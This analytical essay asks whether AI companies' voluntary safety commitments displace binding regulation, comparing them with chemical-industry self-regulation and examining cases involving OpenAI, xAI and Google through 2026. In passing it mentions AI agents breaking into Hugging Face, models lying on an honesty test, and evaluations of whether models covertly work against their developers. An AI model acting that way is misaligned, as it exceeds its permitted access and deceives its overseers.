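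Voluntary promises can also be a result of weak pressure for binding rules, rather than its cause. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may turn to weak tools, such as offering firms publicity and some technical help for reaching environmental goals, because political opposition has already ruled out a tax. The White House commitments of 2023 could be a similar case, since the administration faced a divided Congress. If no law was going to pass, the commitments did not prevent one, and their critics are mistaking a result of weak political support for its cause.

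### What voters, activists and officials do

Companies might also weaken the demand for a law by persuading people that it is no longer needed. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups whose demands can lead to environmental laws. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped the researchers reach the activists.

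The experiments tested how people responded when they learned that firms had adopted a voluntary environmental programme. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effects were strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra described the strategy as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that firms are already working on the problem, so there is no need to pursue onerous regulations. He thinks stock exchanges may have done something similar with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply.

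The result for activists and officials is more troubling than the result for voters, because activists organise campaigns and officials write rules, while most voters will never do anything about a particular regulation. Activists and officials also know the subject better, so they might have been expected to recognise a modest programme as modest.

Still, a survey captures an immediate reaction to a short description. Outside a survey, activists who hear about a new company pledge will soon also hear other activists explain what is wrong with it. People who say they support a campaign may not work for it, and a campaign is harder to run when fewer people will. There is also little research on this question. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, observed that scholars had generally not asked whether private governance changes what voters want,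 and named the work of Malhotra and colleagues as a notable exception.

Nobody seems to have published a version of the experiment that uses AI companies' safety promises. Full participation had a strong effect in the experiment, which suggests that the AI pledges may have less influence than the environmental programmes did. Some of the Seoul signatories did not publish the frameworks they had promised, and many developers never signed either joint pledge. A legislator who wants binding rules can point to these gaps.

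Polls show that most people still want binding rules for AI three years after the first joint pledge. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between policies with randomly varied features. Respondents strongly supported regulating AI and generally preferred public governance to private self-regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 per cent of American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. The institute advocates stronger AI policy, which may have affected its question wording, but the margin is wide.

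These polls don't show whether companies' promises reduce support for binding rules. Support might have been higher if companies had promised nothing, and many respondents have probably never heard of the promises. To find out, researchers would have to tell half the respondents about a company's safety framework and then compare the two halves' support for a law.

The effect may be smaller than in the environmental experiments, because a promise can reassure only people who believe it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reported that 43 per cent of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed primarily to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were designed primarily to protect the public. A third said they didn't know enough to answer, and a well-publicised promise might persuade some of them.

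The AI Policy Institute's survey also found something that resembles displacement. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when respondents could choose safety standards instead. People will evidently give up a drastic measure if they can have a milder one. However, the milder option here was also a set of rules, and only 6 per cent wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. A company that offers a promise instead of rules is asking the public for a larger concession.

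### Policies on paper

Displacement would matter less if companies kept the promises that had reassured people. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave an influential account of why organisations often don't keep theirs. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because society regards them as proper. A hospital, school or company with the expected departments and procedures gains legitimacy, which brings money and protection from criticism. But the procedures may not suit the work, and different parts of society may expect incompatible ones.

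Organisations deal with this by decoupling their formal structure from their daily activity. They keep their goals vague, leave the details to professionals and avoid inspecting the results closely. Meyer and Rowan's examples include schools, which carefully control who may teach and which courses count towards a qualification but pay much less attention to what happens in the classroom. This doesn't require anyone to lie. Teachers, parents and administrators assume good faith, and a strict inspection would embarrass everyone. An AI company could likewise have a safety framework that its staff sincerely support but that seldom changes a release date.

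Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental code, is probably the best-studied test of this. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989, after the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent in a decade. The industry's reputation suffered most from the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that a whole industry often bears the costs when its firms fail to regulate themselves. This gives well-run companies a reason to want rules for the others.

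The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified what firms had to do but not what they had to achieve. One code required ongoing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a firm could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody outside the firm had to check it. The association had never expelled a firm for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

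King and Lenox used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare member firms with other chemical firms. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each plant with plants of similar size in the same line of business. Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong to the programme, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their part of the industry.

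Members of the programme did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster. The programme still looked successful because the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms that stayed outside it. If so, the programme did lead to cleaner production, but mainly at non-member firms.

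The researchers acknowledge that member firms may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members at the start. This would have made members look dirtier in 1990 and could have distorted later comparisons. The researchers' models also explained only a small part of the variation between firms.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found a worse result in a later study with a larger sample, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from other differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, the study used information such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. It estimated that plants owned by participating firms increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, during a period when pollution across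 the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, found the opposite for accidents. Participation reduced them by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69 per cent. A second method, matching participating plants with similar non-participating ones, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Even on the smaller estimate, the programme avoided losses of about $180 million a year.

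A likely explanation for the difference is that explosions harm the company itself, while pollution mostly harms other people. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and halts its production, so managers have reason to follow good advice about preventing one. King and Lenox had listed sharing useful techniques as one way a code might work without penalties, but this works only if the firm gains from using them.

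If this explanation is right, some AI promises should do better than others. A company that guards its model weights against theft is protecting its most valuable property, and it would probably do much of this without a promise. A promise to delay a profitable release because the model might help a stranger commit a crime is more like a promise to cut pollution, and closer to what critics want a law to require.

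King and Lenox add that a code makes bad companies harder to pick out. Without one, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Firms that have all signed the same document look alike. After an accident, a firm can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A careless AI company can likewise use weak industry practice in its own defence, although defenders of AI promises hope that courts will use industry practice against such companies.

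The association eventually tightened the programme, requiring independent certification of every participant from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal government report that his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving Responsible Care. That would put the episode at 2 on the response scale for the rewritten rules, or 3 if certification changed what happened in the plants. The researchers could criticise the programme's results because it had published aims to measure them against. They also needed the emissions data that a federal law had required companies to report since the late 1980s, without which nobody could have tested the promise.

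Government inspectors also seem to affect whether firms keep their promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to facilities that reported their own violations and promised to keep policing themselves. The study examined whether these facilities' compliance then improved.

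Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities that had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions were also more likely to follow through, while those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to. The researchers concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

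This finding makes displacement look worse. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms restrain themselves because they feel threatened. If firms are also least likely to keep promises made under threat, legislators who accept a promise instead of a law may be accepting the least reliable kind. The comparison with AI is loose, because the facilities faced penalties for particular violations, while an AI company faces a possible new law. But the facilities' promises were also backed by inspectors and an existing law, and few AI promises have had either.

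### Ethics washing and safety-washing

Critics of the technology industry were making a version of the argument that voluntary promises displace binding rules before today's AI safety frameworks existed. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of sets of principles for ethical AI. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, wrote in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that governments unable or unwilling to regulate were treating ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option, and that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'".

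Wagner proposed criteria for telling serious ethical commitments from the rest, including participation by outsiders, independent oversight and a clear statement of how the commitment relates to the law. The Seoul pledge does poorly on independent oversight, but its text makes clear that it is not legally binding.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and so delay effective regulation. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". By his count, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. He had worked on a list of uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members objected to the phrase "red lines", and the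 group's 2019 guidelines used "critical concerns" instead.

He also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. The European Union later adopted a binding AI Act in 2024 that prohibits some forms of social scoring, so in this case the nonbinding guidelines did not permanently take the place of law.

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT Media Lab researcher, described in a 2019 article for *The Intercept*, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, how companies had funded academic work on AI ethics. He argued that the field's language suited an industry effort to "avoid legally enforceable restrictions of controversial technologies". He distinguished purely voluntary principles, moderate laws that ask for technical adjustments without much affecting profits, and restrictive laws that curb or ban a technology. He wrote that companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third.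 Promises can therefore displace stricter rules even when a law passes, if the law demands little more than companies had already promised.

Ochigame's evidence about the companies' money and motives makes it plausible that they intended to avoid regulation, but showing that they succeeded would require evidence about particular laws and why those laws failed.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted much of this criticism but thought it could go too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she described how companies came to associate ethics with self-regulation and "shallow appearances of ethical behavior". She also objected to critics who dismissed moral reasoning altogether, since people need it to decide what the law should require. Similarly, a legislator who rejects a company's safety-testing methods because the company published them for show may be rejecting the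 only methods available.

Simeon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, made the same charge when AI companies began to publish *responsible scaling policies*, the name that Anthropic and METR's predecessor gave to the first safety frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (October 2023), he argued that other industries first decide how likely and how severe a harm they will accept, then show that their risk is below that level, whereas the scaling policies set capability thresholds without specifying how much risk would remain. He thought the framework let companies get away with "overselling while underdelivering", and he wanted them to call the documents voluntary safety commitments so that nobody would mistake them for more.

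Campos's complaint about the name amounts to a worry that voluntary policies will take the place of binding rules. A legislator who hears that companies have policies for scaling responsibly may conclude that someone has dealt with the problem. Whether he was right about the policies themselves is partly a technical question. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe reliably, so a company that stated one might be offering false precision. But companies could still have stated what level of risk they considered acceptable, which would have let outsiders dispute it.

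Companies can also gain undeserved credit from test results. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. On many safety benchmarks, models did better largely because they were more capable overall. A company could therefore report better safety scores with every new model without doing any additional safety work, and an official who took these scores as progress would see less need for a law.

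### Practice before law

Supporters of scaling policies reply that these policies give lawmakers something specific to require. In *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which had just published such a policy, argued that a general call to pause AI development gives a government little to work with because it leaves open when the pause should begin and end. A scaling policy sets conditions for both. If several companies have already accepted such conditions, campaigners can ask for a law that makes everyone follow them, and the companies will find it hard to call the idea unworkable.

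The first part of the reply is that voluntary access helped governments build expertise. Officials cannot write a sensible rule about dangerous capabilities until somebody has worked out how to test for them, and for several years most of the people who could do so worked for the companies. In November 2024 the British and American government AI safety institutes published the results of joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release. No law required Anthropic to give them access. The staff who ran those tests could later help write or enforce a binding rule.

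Keeping a voluntary promise can also turn a company from an opponent of regulation into a supporter. Suppose a company keeps its promise by spending $30 million on a safety measure, and loses another $15 million in sales to a rival that doesn't adopt it. A law requiring the measure of both companies would cost the first company nothing extra and would win back the $15 million, so it has a reason to support the law. If it had made no promise and spent nothing on the measure, the law would have cost it $30 million.

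This works only for companies that carry out their promises. A company that doesn't follow its own policy isn't spending the 30, so it would bear the full cost of a law and will probably lobby against the bill. A company's response to a bill that would require what it has already promised is a fairly good test of whether the promise was real. This resembles the test Andrew Critch proposed for reformative hypocrisy. However, companies can hide their response by lobbying through trade associations.

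The coalition also has a limit, because the company in this example gains from a law that requires what it already does but would still oppose a stricter one. In the earlier example, a company whose voluntary testing was worth 20 to the public might support a law worth 20 and fight the law worth 60. So a promise may make a weak law more likely and a strong law less likely. Defenders and critics of voluntary commitments could then both be right, because they are thinking of different laws. A weak law would still be better than the promise, since the company couldn't withdraw it and legislators could tighten it later. But once a weak law has passed, campaigners for the stronger one have less to gain, and Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict that fewer of them will keep campaigning.

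The nuclear power industry shows how private and public control can work together. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its staff inspect members' plants. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. The institute had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which could then carry out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored its peers' criticism therefore had to consider what the regulator would do. But the regulator already existed, and the utilities did not persuade the government to replace it with the institute.

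King later concluded from cases like these that effective programmes rely on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and have clear and impartial ways of checking compliance. Under those conditions, AI companies' promises might help build the expertise for a law. If the promises convince legislators that no law is coming, they remove part of the pressure that would have made companies keep them.

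## What have journalists and watchdog groups achieved by quoting companies' promises?

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises because a federal law made firms report their toxic releases. No similar law made AI companies report on their safety work when they signed the White House commitments in 2023. Researchers and reporters have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish, what insiders tell them and what spokespeople say when asked.

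### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators, which covered whether a company stores the weights securely, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point for each indicator that it met according to documents it had published by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company largely controlled its own score.

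OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13. The average, according to the published abstract of Wang and colleagues, was 52 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies on zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23 per cent for this commitment, apparently because one table gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.)

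The low scores mean that outsiders reading these companies' documents could not tell whether the companies had kept the promise. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting obliges companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models at all.

High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they make no models that produce either. All sixteen got the point for reporting what their models can do, which market forces encourage them to do anyway. Companies also kept their points when their other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms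 prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 76 per cent. Because the companies earned about half the available points, the two would have agreed about half the time by chance. The wording of the commitments evidently left a lot to judgement, and the whole team had to settle the disagreements by discussion.

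The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report on each commitment after about six months, partly to make clear what they would have done without the commitment. The Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies, most recently in a 2026 index, and repeated scores could at least show a trend.

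Reporters can question companies directly, which a scorer working from documents cannot do. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention explicitly. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be considered a precursor. This reply counts as an explanation, so it rates a 1 on the response scale. The article also reported that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who find flaws excluded flaws in its models. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. OpenAI may have widened the scheme in the meantime, or the scorers may have been more lenient.

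*We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's adviser on AI, who said in September 2024 that companies had kept their promise to publish a report with each major new system. Six months later, Google released a flagship model without such a report.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem (*compute* is computing power). The team was its main bet, but OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

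In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, after its two leaders had announced their departures. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that it had struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, then reported for *Fortune* on the accounts of half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team. They said it had never received anything close to a fifth, and that managers had routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. They differed mainly over when the trouble had started. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

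One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. The pledge could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the second reading, nobody could show a breach before the middle of 2027.

The phrase "secured to date" also makes the pledge smaller than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and its capacity then tripled every year. A fifth of the original 100 is 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. In the fourth year the company would have 2,700 units, and the promised 5 would be less than 0.2 per cent of that.

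On 22 July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety", citing both OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article. If not, they asked for the actual percentage.

OpenAI answered nine days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. OpenAI's letter added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team's. The original announcement partly supports this, since it mentioned other teams. But it dedicated the computing power to controlling superintelligent systems, and said this work would be in addition to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias and other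 problems with current products. If that existing work now counted too, the promise had become much easier to keep.

The senators had made this easier for OpenAI by leaving "secured to date" and superintelligence out of their paraphrase of the pledge, which let OpenAI agree to a commitment on AI safety in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman reaffirmed a similar version, at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety measures, which taken literally is more computing power for a vaguer purpose.

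OpenAI's answer contained no figures that outsiders could check. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent. The episode rates a 1, because OpenAI explained itself but neither restored the team nor accounted for its computing power. The new wording does not raise the rating to a 2, because rewording a promise so that existing work satisfies it is not a correction.

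### xAI and the Seoul deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and so promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. It published a draft that month. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says the draft consisted largely of placeholders. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and has separately accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law.

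In May 2025 the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had also missed its own deadline for finishing the draft, and the technology press reported it. xAI published a fuller framework in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. Gallagher reports no explanation for the delay. This case scores a 2, since xAI eventually produced the missing document.

The new framework included a limit that outsiders could check. On Gallagher's reading, xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. xAI later released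 Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent.

Quoting the Seoul promise may therefore have helped to produce a more specific promise. Critics could then quote that one too, but their second complaint led only to an explanation. It is also unclear how much the first complaint contributed. At the end of July 2025 xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to have a framework. A few weeks earlier its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages, and researchers at rival companies had criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI had several reasons to publish its framework in August, and the European code was probably the strongest. But if xAI had never signed the Seoul pledge, it would have had no deadline to miss, and reporters would have had less reason to ask about it in May.

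### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised the White House that it would report on the capabilities, limitations and risks of its major new models, and at the Seoul summit it had promised to be open about how it assessed and managed risks. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card, the document in which a developer summarises what a model can do and how it was tested.

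The technology press noticed the missing card within days. A Google executive told *TechCrunch* in early April that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and a longer report later that month, before the model became generally available in June. Press attention may have led Google to publish the card earlier, though Google could also have changed its plans for its own reasons. Publication in April rates a 2.

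In August 2025 sixty members of the British Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. By then the longer report had been public for four months, so the signatories asked Google to set a timetable for future releases. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the outside testers. It did not give a timetable, so the letter itself scored 1.

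The parliamentarians had a reasonable complaint, but the Seoul pledge was awkward to quote in support of it. Companies that signed the pledge promised to be transparent about their safety practices, but they didn't promise to publish a report on the day of release. Google could therefore deny a breach without disputing any of the dates. The White House commitment to publish reports fitted the complaint better, but it was a promise to another country's government. Critics would have had a stronger case if Google had promised to publish a report no later than release. Such a promise is simple to write and easy to check.

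### Two cases from 2026

Google faced a similar question in February 2026. In its safety framework, it promises to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

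The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done more evaluations and that these showed Deep Think could safely be released. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google gave it a separate model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. If so, the first answer was misleading. But Google may still have kept its promise, because the sentence Gallagher quotes commits it to carrying out evaluations and does not mention publishing them. Asking a second time drew out more information, but the response still scores a 1.

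The other case began on 12 September 2026, when Altman promised that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic had made the same pledge after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised that the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

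OpenAI announced the programme on 16 November, with four research organisations as assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
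- Transluce will spend about six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor training by analysing the inside of models.

Critics compared the programme with Altman's words. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI chooses in advance which employees Apollo may speak to, and the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had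 proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Mowshowitz quotes the same footnote.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz reported no change to the terms about a week after the announcement, so the criticism rates a 1 so far.

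Some of the terms protect the assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The access also lasts much longer than the six days OpenAI gave the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step but concludes that it falls well short of the pledge. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

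According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed on 29 September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can point to the weaker one. Critics can embarrass the company by quoting the stronger one, but nobody has the authority to overrule its choice.

### Did quoting the promise make the difference?

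| Case | Who quoted the promise | Response | Level | Without the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | *Fortune*, five senators | Restated the pledge more broadly | 1 | The senators would probably have written anyway, but not about computing power |
| xAI's Seoul framework, 2025 | Midas Project, press | Published a full framework six months late | 2 | Probably published because of the European code |
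| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Press | Published the card three weeks after release | 2 | Probably published, perhaps later |
| The same model, August 2025 | Sixty British parliamentarians | Denied a breach | 1 | The letter rested on the pledge |
| Google's Deep Think, 2026 | Midas Project | Gave two different explanations | 1 | Google could have ignored the question more easily |
| OpenAI's assessors, 2026 | Researchers, press | Said access would deepen | 1 so far | Some outside review likely after the breach |

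These cases are all disputes that reached the public, so they leave out promises that companies kept quietly, breaches that nobody discovered, and plans that companies changed because they expected reporters to quote their promises. If Elster is right about hypocrisy, much of the effect should be in that last group, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

In May 2024, OpenAI changed what it did after two complaints about its conduct, neither of which depended on a published safety promise. In the week before Kahn's article appeared, Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, and Altman promised to change the exit agreements. OpenAI also withdrew a ChatGPT voice after complaints that it imitated the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had hired lawyers. Both responses are a 3 on the response scale. OpenAI did not reply at first to the complaint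 that did quote a promise, and gave an explanation two months later.

The comparison isn't quite a fair test of promises. A company can easily withdraw a voice or amend a contract, and in both cases identifiable people had a grievance, one of them with lawyers. Giving a fifth of its 2023 computing power to long-term research would have left OpenAI with less for its products. Still, the comparison suggests a company's response depends more on how much it must give up and who is complaining than on whether critics can quote its own words.

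Quoting the pledge achieved something that general criticism probably would not have. Without the 20 per cent figure, a research team's complaint about too few chips would have been an ordinary budget dispute, and five senators would hardly have made it their first question. OpenAI then had to put its interpretation of the pledge in writing, so anyone can compare it with the original announcement. Altman's phrase about employee access helped his critics in much the same way in 2026. They could argue about Slack and lists of approved staff instead of having to argue about how much access an outside assessor should have.

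Late publication stays at 2 on the response scale because a safety report is most useful while people are deciding whether to use a model or object to its release, and people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks before its card appeared. One could argue for a 3 where the company had promised to publish something, since publishing is then the conduct in question. A better sign of changed conduct is whether the next report arrives on time. Google did publish a card with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but by then California's new law required developers to publish such reports with new frontier models, so the law may be the reason. xAI released a model above its own limit a week after publishing its late framework.

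## Can employees hold a company to its own promises?

Anyone could notice that Google had not published a model card, but usually only staff can see how closely a company monitors a model during testing. *Fortune* could report on OpenAI's computing pledge because half a dozen people familiar with the team were willing to talk.

An earlier breach came to light in the same way. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from OpenAI's safety board. In a 2024 letter to Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan noted that Microsoft first denied the test and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee had described it. The admission scores 1 on the response scale, but reporters would hardly have known to ask about the test without the employee's account.

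Employees can also hurt a company by leaving. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies fear their staff will conclude that they work for the bad guys, because the companies would then struggle to hire and keep the people they need. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the company's staff showed how much power this gives them. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 per cent of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he was back within days. But the board was supposed to hold Altman to the company's mission, so the staff had used their power to remove a check on him. Many of them also owned shares in OpenAI, and shareholders don't always want the company to slow down.

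Some employees took the job because of the promises, which gives them a personal grievance when the company breaks its word. They can express it in several ways:

| Route | What it can achieve | What the employee risks |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting internally | A correction before any harm occurs | Managers may ignore the objection or come to distrust the person |
| Resigning and speaking out | Public attention | Salary, unearned shares and any further view of what the company does |
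| Signing an open letter | Safety in numbers | Exposure, if few colleagues sign |
| Reporting to a regulator | An investigation by someone with legal powers | Retaliation, if the law doesn't cover the report |
| Filing a court brief | A judge learns how staff understood the promise | Cost and hostility, and it works only if somebody has already sued |

Staff also talk to journalists without permission. Much of the evidence about AI companies has come from these leaks, but the sources risk being fired and perhaps sued.

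Resignations can have a large effect even when nobody quotes a promise. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the technology. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by *Hindustan Times*, reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development afterwards. Weeks later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Both men could speak more freely after leaving, but they could no longer observe breaches from inside the company.

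### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit terms, which Vox revealed in May 2024, gave the people best able to report a broken safety promise the most to lose by reporting it. People who left the company could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it or reveal that they had made this promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused and expected to forfeit equity that the *New York Times* valued at about $1.7 million.

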